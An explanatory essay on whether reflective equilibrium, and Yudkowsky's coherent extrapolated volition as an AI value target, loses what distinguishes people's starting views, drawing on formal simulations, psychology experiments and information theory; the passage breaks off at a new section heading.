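# Does reflective equilibrium discard the information it starts from?

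## What is reflective equilibrium, and what is it accused of losing?

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when her judgments about particular cases, her general principles and her background beliefs all fit together, after she has revised any that conflicted. The term also refers to the method of reaching that state. Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic in 1954, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as Brun, Betz and Beisbart recount in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

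Reflective equilibrium is one example of a refinement process, a procedure that takes a person's present values (the input) and returns an improved version (the output). If people with very different inputs all ended up with nearly the same output, one might suspect that the output came from the procedure rather than from their original values.

### How the procedure works

In Goodman's original case, the judgments are about single inferences, and the principles are rules of inference. A logician amends a rule if it licenses an inference she cannot accept, and gives up an inference if it breaks a rule she is unwilling to amend. Neither the rules nor the inferences take precedence in general.

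Rawls carried this over to morality, but he started only from considered judgments, which a person makes calmly, with adequate information, and without standing to gain from the answer. He also let people set aside judgments in which they have little confidence. David Lewis would let in all opinions, and Joseph Raz argued that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection but gives no reason to dismiss it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also faintly feels the appeal of equality and liberty. If he leaves out the faint judgments, he loses what might have corrected the rest. So some information can be lost before any adjustment begins, and philosophers disagree over whether this is an improvement.

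The adjustment goes back and forth. A person may be sure that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man to stop a riot, and also find it plausible that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare. If framing the man would save many lives, she cannot keep both views. She can give up the judgment, which philosophers call biting the bullet, or amend the principle, say by adding that nobody may punish the innocent. She then tests the amended principle on other cases, where it may conflict with another of her judgments, and continues until she finds nothing left to change. The principle may also apply to cases on which she had no view, and she then forms one.

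How much she changes depends on the version of the method. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match her initial judgments and makes only small corrections to those judgments. Rawls described this version without endorsing it. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels defended, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology, economics or the philosophy of personal identity, and she may revise any judgment. Taken literally, the wide version requires her to consider every principle her judgments might plausibly conform to and every relevant argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

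Narrow equilibrium keeps nearly all of the input, prejudices included, while wide equilibrium may keep very little. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as those against religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. Michael DePaul went further, allowing that a person may come under the influence of Marx or Nietzsche, undergo something like a conversion, and end with beliefs that have no continuity with her old ones, all without breaking any rule of the method. Catherine Elgin wants more continuity. In her version, initial commitments carry a presumption in their favour, and a person needs a reason to give one up.

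Even a conversion requires that the person be persuaded, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an elegant theory does not change her equilibrium at all unless it persuades her. This suggests that the output always depends on her in some sense. It does not follow that the output retains anything peculiar to her, since the same arguments might persuade everybody.

The word "equilibrium" is also ambiguous. Philosophers mostly mean a provisional state of coherence, which a new case or argument may upset. Rawls accepted that several equilibria may be open to a single person, and that the course of her reflection may affect which one she reaches. Writers on extrapolated volition (explained below) usually mean a final, stable state, consisting of the views a person would hold after weighing every argument there is. Mathematically, that state is a fixed point. If *f* is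 the process and *y* a view, then *y* is a fixed point when *f*(*y*) = *y*, so that applying the process again changes nothing. The basin of attraction of *y* is the set of starting views from which the process leads to *y*.

Nobody has shown that a person's moral views would in fact settle in this way. But the complaint about lost information applies most directly to the final state. Two people who share a provisional equilibrium may disagree again next year, but once reflection reaches a fixed point, more of the same reflection will not bring back anything it has removed.

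### Extrapolated volition

The question became pressing through a proposal about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what people should want a machine far more capable than themselves to do. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

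A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. The last condition matters in another of Yudkowsky's cases, in which Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition. So extrapolation is supposed to drop some of what a person starts with, by standards she already holds.

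*Coherent* extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to all of humanity together. The machine should work out what people would want if they had also "grown up farther together", and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60%, so Yudkowsky did not intend a majority vote. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which nearly all extrapolated humans might want a machine not to turn them into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips, without interfering in their choice of toppings.

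So a person's particulars, the features that distinguish her starting view from other people's, can drop out at two steps. They may disappear when the machine extrapolates her own volition, or they may survive that step but fail to match what other people want when the volitions are combined. In the pizza case, everyone still has a favourite topping, but the machine has no mandate to act on it. Critics who say the process loses the person must object to the individual step or show that the combining step does damage of its own.

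Some of what Yudkowsky wrote gives the complaint some support. He pictured a detailed model of each individual mind, but added that most of the fine details might only add to "spread", his word for unpredictability in what a person would come to want, or might not agree enough with the rest of humanity to matter. He wrote that he would enjoy knowing that the extrapolation took his own details and choices into account, but guessed that CEV could work without this. If extrapolating actual people turned out badly, one of his fallbacks was to start instead from "an idealized generic human", which would leave out the particulars of individual people.

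These passages prove less than they may seem to, because they mostly concern the volition of a population, and a summary of a population can omit individual details without anybody losing them. For example, a census total leaves out people's ages without changing them. Yudkowsky also did not promise that people would converge. He insisted that the process must not force wishes to agree, and he allowed that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. He thought that even different future versions of one man, Fred, each educated enough to design an AI, would probably design different ones.

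### The objection

One can set out the objection as follows.

Premise 1: Very different starting minds reach similar outputs.

Premise 2: A process with that property discards what distinguished those minds.

Premise 3: A process that discards this does not refine a person's own values.

Conclusion: Reflective equilibrium, at least in its final form, does not refine a person's own values.

This form is a reconstruction from online discussions of Yudkowsky's proposal, where people have put forward parts of it but not the whole.

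In one such discussion, a participant said that his own CEV, his wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would all be quite different. Another replied that this depends on which features of a mind are extrapolated. If the extrapolation starts from each person's current values, the four results will probably differ. If it instead identifies the cognitive architecture standard to the species and builds a utopia for that kind of mind, the differences between the four people play no role. He thought the species version was closer in spirit to the original proposal, but admitted that this was partly interpretation. Yudkowsky's talk of modelling each individual mind doesn't fit that reading well. The first participant answered that such an algorithm would not derive "my CEV in any useful sense", which is more or less premise 3.

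The objection to the species version is both easy to make and not very interesting, because that version leaves out people's particulars from the start, and convergence follows from its design. Reflective equilibrium begins from a person's own judgments, so if two people with different judgments converge, something must have happened to their differences along the way, and it takes further argument to say what.

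A different commenter asked how much information it would take to express the CEV of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The commenter also wondered whether all CEVs converge, with the worm growing cleverer to feed itself better until it inevitably became superintelligent. If its final values then matched those of an extrapolated human, the worm could hardly have contributed much to them, and the human might not have either. People have already objected in similar discussions that simple animals have no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate their wishes, so asking for their CEV makes no sense. This seems right about the worm, but people do have such wishes and can feed them into the process, which limits what the example can establish about them.

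Some supporters of extrapolation hope that Premise 1 is true, so it is not a caricature by critics. A comment under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* defends the claim that it should not matter "who does the job", because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", a destination that many starting points lead to, whatever the route. If there is one, people have much less reason to fight over whose values an AI extrapolates, but this same convergence troubles the objector. The dispute is still going on. The essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* takes the hopeful side, and *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* takes the other. One commenter under the latter guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy in their makeup, even when they are under no pressure.

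The premises need different kinds of support. Premise 1, that different minds end up alike, is a factual claim, and in one large simulation study that Brun and colleagues describe, agents with different initial views seldom ended with the same one. Premise 2 looks like a matter of logic, because if several inputs lead to the same output, nobody can tell from the output which one it came from. But much depends on whether the output is the principles a person professes at the end or everything she then wants and does. Premise 3 is a claim about value, and it is probably too strong as stated, since Fred is better off for losing his belief about box A.

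Critics of Rawls have often made the opposite complaint, that reflective equilibrium keeps too much of what it starts from. Richard Brandt thought it did little more than reshuffle the prejudices a person began with. Both criticisms could be right only if the process kept some parts of its input and lost others, so it helps to follow an example with several parts.

### Mira and Tomas

Mira and Tomas each begin with a factual error, a taste and a loyalty. Mira wrongly believes that her local hospital turns away patients who cannot pay. She wants quiet, and she promised her mother, who has since died, that she would never sell the family house. Tomas wrongly believes that the newcomers in his home town pay no local taxes. He wants music, and he thinks he owes the town some years of work because it paid for his schooling.

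Mira and Tomas both reflect for a very long time, with all the facts and arguments they could ask for, and end up professing the same principles. Their errors have presumably gone, and neither would want them back. But the principles also don't mention quiet, music, the house or the town, for more than one possible reason. Mira may have stopped caring about quiet, or she may love it as much as ever but not regard it as a matter of principle. She may have concluded that promises to the dead do not bind the living, or she may keep the house because of a general principle about promises that Tomas also accepts.

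## Do people who start from different views end in the same place?

Mira and Tomas end up professing the same principles by stipulation. Observation can't settle whether real people would, because nobody has ever reflected for long enough with all the facts and arguments available. Philosophers have instead argued about what the method allows and simulated it on computers. Psychologists and political scientists have studied people who reflect for a few minutes or a weekend.

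### Settling on a view, and settling on the same view

Philosophers speak of *intrapersonal* convergence when a person would reach the same equilibrium from her starting view however her reflection went. Premise 1 is about *interpersonal* convergence, which requires people with different starting views to reach the same equilibrium. Interpersonal convergence depends on the intrapersonal kind, because if Mira could end up with either of two views, even an exact copy of her might disagree with her.

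Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that the method does not guarantee that people who follow it will reach the same views. They grant, for the sake of argument, that each person who follows it without error reaches a single equilibrium. They then imagine someone whose considered judgments include a moral duty to kill people at random now and then. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments allow this one, because they restrict the circumstances in which a person judges but not what he judges. If his other views fit with it well enough, he can follow the method perfectly and still believe in the duty, while others who follow it just as well reject it.

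Kelly and McGrath count this against the method. They suggest that a good method should bring rational inquirers closer together over time, and they would have people start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. The worry about lost information depends on people converging, so the random killer is a counterexample to premise 1. But the example shows only that divergence is possible, not how common it would be, and a belief in random killing might not survive if the believer really weighed every argument.

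Folke Tersman has proposed a way to narrow the gap before reflection begins. As Brun and colleagues report, he argues that if a person finds that her peers dispute a judgment, it no longer counts as a considered judgment and she should not use it as input. On this view the random killer would probably have to set his judgment aside. Tersman admits that people then have fewer judgments to work with, so a single person's reflection is more likely to leave several equilibria open. The proposal also removes some of the differences between people at the start, and any convergence that results from this owes little to reflection.

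According to Kelly and McGrath, people fail to converge because they start from different views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, agree that the method does not guarantee that people will converge, but dispute this explanation. They argue that two people can start from the same principle and the same intuitions, make no mistakes, and end up with different views, because the method leaves some choices open. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more or less strict about how closely a case must resemble the principle's central example. Each of these options applies the method correctly, and each affects what she can do later.

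Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested whether people who start from different views end in the same place by simulating groups of ten agents. In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case that differs from the central one in no more features than the tolerance allows. The agents have intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. They take the cases one at a time and do not communicate. When the ten agents began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. A shared starting principle helped, but the agents still drifted apart, and they drifted further when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. They agreed well only when they also took the cases in the same order, ranked the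 features in the same way, had equally many intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts by the same strategy. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

The model probably exaggerates the drift, because an agent never reconsiders a case she has accepted or rejected and may change her principle only in ways that preserve her earlier verdicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that every agent reaches some equilibrium, but Rawls allowed people to revise any judgment at any time. The simulation is good evidence that choices made along the way can keep people apart, but weaker evidence that they would do so if people could reflect without a time limit.

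### A model in which every judgment can change

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model without this restriction. It has a fixed pool of sentences on some topic, including the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's initial commitments are the sentences she accepts at the start. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict one another in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

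The person then alternates between two steps. She first keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest overall score. Then she keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. If several options tie for the highest score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. She stops when neither step changes anything, which is the model's version of a fixed point. She always reaches one, because the pool is finite and every change raises the score.

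The score is a weighted sum:

*Z* = α*A* + σ*S* + φ*F*, where α + σ + φ = 1.

*A* stands for account, the fit between the theory and her current commitments. *S* stands for systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. *F* stands for faithfulness, the extent to which she still holds the commitments she began with. If *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one, then

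*A* = 1 − (*d*/*N*)²

*S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)²

*F* = 1 − (*e*/*N*)²

The value of *d* is the sum of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which she has no view. The theory has *p* principles and *c* sentences in its content, and *e* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed.

Adding new commitments does not reduce *F*, and because of the square, giving up a single old one reduces it very little. With seven sentences in the pool, the first loss lowers *F* by 1/49, the second by a further 3/49 and the third by a further 5/49. So the term discourages a wholesale change of mind but gives little protection to any particular judgment. It also treats all initial commitments alike, although a real person is surer of some than of others. (Whether a process ought to be faithful at all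 is a separate question. Beisbart and colleagues mention two possible reasons: the initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and a person who gives up too many of them may have changed the subject.)

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

- *s*₁: A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
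- *s*₂: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *s*₃: A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- *s*₄: A person must let five others die if saving them requires killing someone.

The last sentence implies *s*₁, *s*₃ and the negation of *s*₂. Suppose a person accepts the first three and has no view on the fourth, and that the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

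She first looks for a theory. If she takes *s*₄ as her only principle, it contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence on which she has no view, so *d* = 1.3 and *A* = 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Both *S* and *F* equal 1, and the total is 0.942. She could instead adopt her three judgments as three principles. The fit would then be nearly perfect, but *S* would fall to 0.75 and the total to 0.909, so she chooses *s*₄.

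Next she reconsiders her commitments given *s*₄. If she accepts *s*₄ and keeps *s*₂, she scores 0.966. If she accepts *s*₄ and reverses *s*₂, the fit is perfect, *F* falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375, and she scores 0.994. She therefore concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Further steps change nothing, so she stops with two of her three original judgments intact.

A different balance of weights would have saved the third judgment. Once she has settled on *s*₄, keeping *s*₂ lowers her score by α/16 through account and reversing it lowers her score by φ/16 through faithfulness, so she keeps it only if faithfulness has more weight than account. Different weights might also have stopped her from settling on *s*₄. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, the theory with three principles scores 0.972 and *s*₄ scores 0.951, and she ends up keeping all three judgments and rejecting *s*₄.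 The low weight on systematicity changes her choice of theory here. Faithfulness depends only on her commitments, so it cannot affect that choice directly.

A second example, from Beisbart and colleagues, involves people with different starting views and two principles, P and Q, that contradict each other. P implies *a*, *b*, *c* and not-*d*, while Q implies *c*, *d*, *e* and not-*b*. One person starts with *a*, *b* and *c*. A second starts with these three and Q. A third accepts *a*, *b*, *c*, not-*d* and *e* but has no view on Q. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, all three end with P and exactly what follows from it, although the second has to give up Q and the third *e*. But a person who starts with *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* has equally good reasons to adopt P and to adopt Q, and a random choice decides between them. So the same model, with the same weights, can lead people with different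 views to the same position but can also fail to give one person a unique answer.

### How often simulated people converge

Freivogel used the model to measure how common each outcome is. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over pools of seven sentences and drew two random starting views for each, 26,000 in all. He counted only the runs that ended in a *full* equilibrium, in which no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and the commitments match the content of the theory exactly. About half of the starting views (13,621) reached at least one. Freivogel left out the rest because a critic cannot fairly blame reflective equilibrium for disagreement between people who have not fully reached it.

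Of the starting views that reached a full equilibrium, 77% could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, each member could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and both reached the same one in 648 of those pairs (27%). So even with the same arguments, two such people usually ended in different places.

Pairs that did not end up with the same view could still have moved closer together, and Freivogel measured this in two ways. One was whether their views were *compatible*, meaning that a person could hold both without contradicting herself, given the arguments. Only 7% of the pairs were compatible at the start, and 31% were at the end. Of the pairs that started out incompatible, 27% became compatible, but 17% of those that started out compatible became incompatible. Pairs became incompatible when any theory that covered both people's judgments would have been unwieldy, so each person adopted a neater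 theory that ruled out the other's. Compatibility is a weak form of agreement, since two views can be compatible just because they cover different claims.

His other measure, *similarity*, compares two people's views sentence by sentence. A contradiction counts as two points of difference, a sentence that only one of them has a view on counts as one, and the total is scaled so that identical views score 1. Reflection raised average similarity from 0.46 to 0.57, so people ended up somewhat closer together. Pairs that started out more alike also tended to end up more alike, which means final views still depended a good deal on initial ones.

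In a further experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the process from all 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 possible starting views. In a typical set, 870 starting views reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. In one set that he describes in detail, 1,143 starting views led to 22 equilibria, and the median equilibrium was reached from 23 starting views. The starting views that lead to the same equilibrium form a basin of attraction in the sense defined earlier, except that these basins can overlap where a tie leaves a person with more than one possible endpoint. Premise 1 is partly true in this model, because many starting views merge, but they merge into about twenty outputs rather than one.

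Across those outputs, in all 30 sets, every sentence in the pool was accepted in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another. The possible outputs of a single starting view covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs. These results fit Kelly and McGrath's example in that a sufficiently unusual starting view can lead someone to accept almost any sentence. But the simulated sentences have no content, so nothing in the model could make a duty to kill at random harder to defend than a duty to be kind.

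Freivogel also repeated the simulations with other weights. The table lists the results in order of increasing weight on faithfulness. The figures for the starting views vary between rows because each row includes only pairs that reached a full equilibrium with those weights.

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same output | Compatible pairs, start and end | Average similarity, start and end | Different outputs from all starting views (median) |
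|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

With the highest weight on faithfulness, only 15% of pairs ended with the same view, and similarity hardly rose. These results can't all be attributed to faithfulness, because the weights must add up to 1 and that row also has the lowest weight on systematicity. The third and fourth rows give a fairer comparison, since systematicity has the same weight in both. Raising faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.25 reduces the share of pairs that end with the same view from 31% to 24% and nearly eliminates the gain in similarity, but the number of different final views stays about the same. In the first three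 rows, faithfulness is constant, and the number of final views doubles as the weight on systematicity falls. So systematicity, the preference for simple theories, seems to determine how many different views people end with, while faithfulness has more influence on whether two people end with the same one.

Philosophers have never agreed on the weights, so it is hard to say whether premise 1 is true of reflective equilibrium as such. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself requires certain weights, whether they depend on the topic, and whether each person may set her own. If people set their own, Mira might care more than Tomas about simplicity, and this difference would be one of their particulars. The members of each simulated pair have the same weights and agree about what follows from what. Real people may have different weights and often disagree about what follows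 from what, so the simulations probably make convergence look easier than it is.

In another respect, the simulations make agreement look harder, because the simulated people never talk to each other. In a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, which Brun and colleagues describe, agents can see how others have classified a case and treat this as a precedent. More communication makes the group more likely to settle on one principle. This result matters for what a society might come to believe, but if someone adopts a view partly because her neighbours hold it, that does not show that her own judgments would have led her to it.

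The 27% figure also doesn't estimate how many real people would agree. The simulations used only seven sentences, while Freivogel notes that one careful application of the method to a real question, about the precautionary principle, involved more than a hundred. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later compared four versions of the model and found that their behaviour depends so heavily on the weights and the size of the pool that they declined to draw general conclusions about how well the versions perform. The simulations do show that a process can satisfy the usual description of reflective equilibrium, reduce disagreement, and still leave people with different views.

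### People who reflect for minutes or days

Experiments cannot reproduce ideal reflection, but they can test some of the assumptions behind it. If the order in which a person considers cases affects the views she ends up with, then those views depend partly on accidents of her history. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman looked for such effects in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), which tested more than 300 professional philosophers, as well as other academics and non-academics. Participants judged moral scenarios, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders, and then said whether they endorsed related general principles. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which principles the philosophers then endorsed, so they seem to have fitted their principles to the judgments they had just made.

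In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario. This did not shrink the order effects, which were also no smaller among participants who said they had a stable opinion beforehand or expertise on the issue. But a short pause in an online questionnaire is very far from ideal reflection. A person with unlimited time could go through the cases in every order and notice that her answers changed. The studies show that philosophical training does not remove the influence of order, but they leave open whether much longer reflection would.

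In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked students to decide a difficult lawsuit, in which a company sued an investor over a message he had posted on an electronic bulletin board. The students had earlier rated the points at issue one by one, in contexts unrelated to the case. Their verdicts divided fairly evenly. By the time they decided, students on each side had shifted their ratings so that most of the points supported their own verdict. The two groups had reached more coherent but opposite views from the same material. Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Holyoak later found similar shifts in what people want. When participants chose between two job offers, one attractive feature of an offer could lead them to rate its other features more favourably.

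In these shifts, as in the tie between P and Q in the model, the materials support two coherent views and a small push decides which one a person adopts. But the participants adjusted their views within a single session, and nobody argued against them. Wide reflective equilibrium would require them to consider the best case for the other verdict, which might undo many of the shifts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that coherence alone fails to bring people to agreement than that full reflection would also fail.

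Deliberative polls come closer to reflection with information and argument. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens on a political issue, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together, usually for a weekend, to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared the rankings participants gave before and after deliberating in several such polls.

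List and colleagues studied whether people who deliberate come to see the options as lying along a common dimension. Suppose voters can arrange three energy policies from the least to the most interventionist, and each voter likes a policy less the further it lies from her favourite. Their preferences are then *single-peaked*. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same arrangement. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that the public had thought about less, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which policy was best did not generally increase.

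The participants had only a weekend, and they were choosing public policies, not revising everything they valued. They also influenced one another, so the change did not come from private reflection alone. Still, this study comes closest of these to testing premise 1 on real people, and it gives the premise little support.

### Would a dictator's extrapolated values be tolerable?

In a 2026 online dispute over whose values an AI might extrapolate, people argued about whether the result would be tolerable for everyone else if a machine worked out what Vladimir Putin would want after ideal reflection and then acted on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was hopeful. His case does not assume that all minds converge. Putin's extrapolated values could differ from everyone else's and still leave other people free to live good lives, and someone with the resources of a whole future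 might treat others well even if he cared about them only mildly. Extrapolation might also remove some of what makes a dictator dangerous, such as false beliefs about his enemies, or hatred that he would disown if he saw it clearly, as Fred would disown his hatred of Steve.

The opposing side points out that not all cruelty rests on a mistake. If a person enjoys the suffering of others and approves of this on reflection, extrapolation has no error to correct. Such people may be rare, but they might well be more common among those who fight their way to absolute power. Kelly and McGrath's random killer is a similar case. If his belief that he has a duty to kill can survive reflection, then some people's extrapolated values would be terrible for the rest of us.

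The simulations and experiments are evidence against the claim that everyone wants the same thing in the end, but they cannot settle the dispute between Habryka and his critics, which is about how bad the remaining differences would be. If premise 1 held without exception, there would be no differences to argue about, because a machine that extrapolated Putin's values would do the same thing as one that extrapolated anyone else's.

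## When does the same output mean that information was lost?

Suppose premise 1 were true after all, and people ended up with the same view wherever they began. According to premise 2, reflection would then have discarded whatever distinguished them at the start. Information theory makes premise 2 precise, and a few small examples show how much of it is true.

### How much an output reveals about its input

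Suppose an observer knows exactly how a refinement process works and sees the view Mira ends with (the output), but doesn't know the view she began with (the input). Mutual information is the number of bits this observer learns about the input from the output. A bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

Call the starting view *X* and the final view *Y*. Before the observer sees *Y*, her uncertainty about *X* is the *entropy* of *X*:

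*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that a person starts from view *x*, and the sum runs over all possible starting views. If there are *n* views and all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n*. Once the observer has seen *Y*, she can rule out every starting view that would have led somewhere else. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible outputs, is *H*(*X*|*Y*), and the mutual information is the difference:

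*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

If the process is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, it keeps *H*(*Y*) bits, the entropy of its outputs, and loses *H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*). In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) proved that this difference is the only measure of loss, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. The total loss over successive stages must be the sum of the losses at each stage. If a coin toss decides between two processes, the loss must be the average of their losses, weighted by the probability of each. A slight change in the process must change the loss only slightly.

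Baez and colleagues' simplest example has two possible inputs and one output. If the inputs are equally likely, the process loses one bit. If only one of them ever occurs, the process loses nothing, because anyone who sees the output already knows the input. So the number of bits lost depends on the range of people who might go through the process, as well as on what it does to each of them, and can't be calculated for Mira alone.

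### Four processes

Mira and Tomas differ in an error, a taste and a loyalty. For simplicity, we can reduce each of these to a yes-or-no question that applies to everybody. Does the person wrongly believe that the hospital turns away patients who cannot pay? Does she prefer quiet to music? Does she feel bound by a promise not to sell the family house? If all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, a starting view contains 3 bits of information.

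| Process | What it does | Possible outputs | Bits kept | Bits kept about taste and loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives everyone the same final view | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Corrects the error and leaves the rest | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Changes nothing | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | Leaves the error and the loyalty but gives everyone the same taste | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Process A is a case where premise 2 holds. It sends all eight views to one output, so an observer who sees that output learns nothing about where the person began. More generally, if people end with exactly the same view whatever they start from, that view cannot contain information about their initial differences, regardless of why they converged.

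It applies only to the output, however. If Mira wrote down her starting view in a diary, the diary still contains all 3 bits.

The word "discards" also suggests that something has gone wrong, which can't be determined from the number of bits. Processes B and D both keep 2 bits, but B corrects people's false belief and leaves them their tastes and loyalties, while D leaves them misinformed and takes away their tastes. Process C keeps more bits than either, but only because it doesn't correct anybody's mistake. If keeping more bits always made a process better, the best way to refine one's values would be to avoid thinking about them.

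A process can keep every bit and still be unfaithful to a person's views. Suppose it reversed all three answers, so that everyone who loved quiet came to love music and everyone who felt bound by the promise stopped caring about it. There would still be eight different outputs, and the observer could work out each starting view by reversing the answers again. The process keeps 3 bits because mutual information measures whether someone could reconstruct the input, but it is unfaithful because nobody still holds any of the views she began with.

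The number of bits lost also doesn't measure how many minds a process has changed. If half of all people believe the falsehood about the hospital, correcting it loses 1 bit. If 90% believe it, a person's answer about the hospital contains only about 0.47 bits, so correcting it loses less information but changes more minds. If everybody believes it, correcting it changes everyone's mind and loses no information.

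Engineers face a similar problem when they clean up a noisy recording, because they want to remove the noise and keep the speech. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, frame the task as minimizing the loss of *relevant* information. If we count only taste and loyalty as relevant, B keeps 2 relevant bits and D keeps 1, a difference the plain count missed. But C also keeps 2, so counting relevant bits cannot show that B is better than C. The engineer also knows beforehand that she wants the speech. For a person's values, somebody has to decide which features are relevant, and information theory doesn't help with that decision.

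### A process that pulls everyone to one point

Premise 1 only claims that outputs are similar, not that they are identical, and this turns out to matter for premise 2. Take a view that is a number from 0 to 10, such as the percentage of her income that a person thinks she ought to give away. At each step of reflection, she moves halfway from her current figure to 6. Mathematicians call such a process a *contraction*, because every step brings any two people closer together. After *n* steps, someone who started at *x*₀ has reached

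*x*ₙ = 6 + (*x*₀ − 6)/2ⁿ

A person who starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, while a person who starts at 10 moves to 8, 7 and 6.5. After ten steps they have reached about 5.994 and 6.004, less than 0.01 apart. The endpoint, 6, doesn't depend on where either of them started. If the process had moved people toward 3 instead, both would have ended at 3. The objector fears this kind of process because the procedure supplies the answer.

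Strictly speaking, though, the process has lost no information after ten steps. Each starting point still has its own output, and anyone who knew that output to enough decimal places could recover the starting figure by multiplying the distance from 6 by 1,024. Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, show that one-to-one functions lose no information and that losses add up over successive stages, so any finite number of halving steps is lossless. The differences vanish only in the limit, where everyone is at exactly 6. By Geiger and Kubin's measure, the loss is then infinite, because the starting figure could have been any of a continuous range of numbers.

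But people don't hold opinions to a thousandth of a percentage point. If the observer can read figures only to two decimal places, she can distinguish about a thousand starting points at first, which is roughly 10 bits. Each step halves the range, so she loses about one bit per step, and after eleven steps she reads everyone's figure as 6.00. So premise 2 needs a qualification when outputs are merely similar. Some of the original difference may remain in principle, but we have to ask whether it is large enough to affect anything the person thinks or does.

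Reflection can also settle down in this way without leading everyone to the same endpoint. Suppose that at each step a person's new figure is a weighted average of the process's target of 6 (50%), her current figure (30%) and her starting figure (20%). A person who began at 0 settles at about 4.3, and a person who began at 10 settles at about 7.1. Each person has exactly one endpoint, but it depends on where she began. The pull towards the starting figure has the same role as faithfulness in the model by Beisbart and colleagues.

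### People who move towards each other

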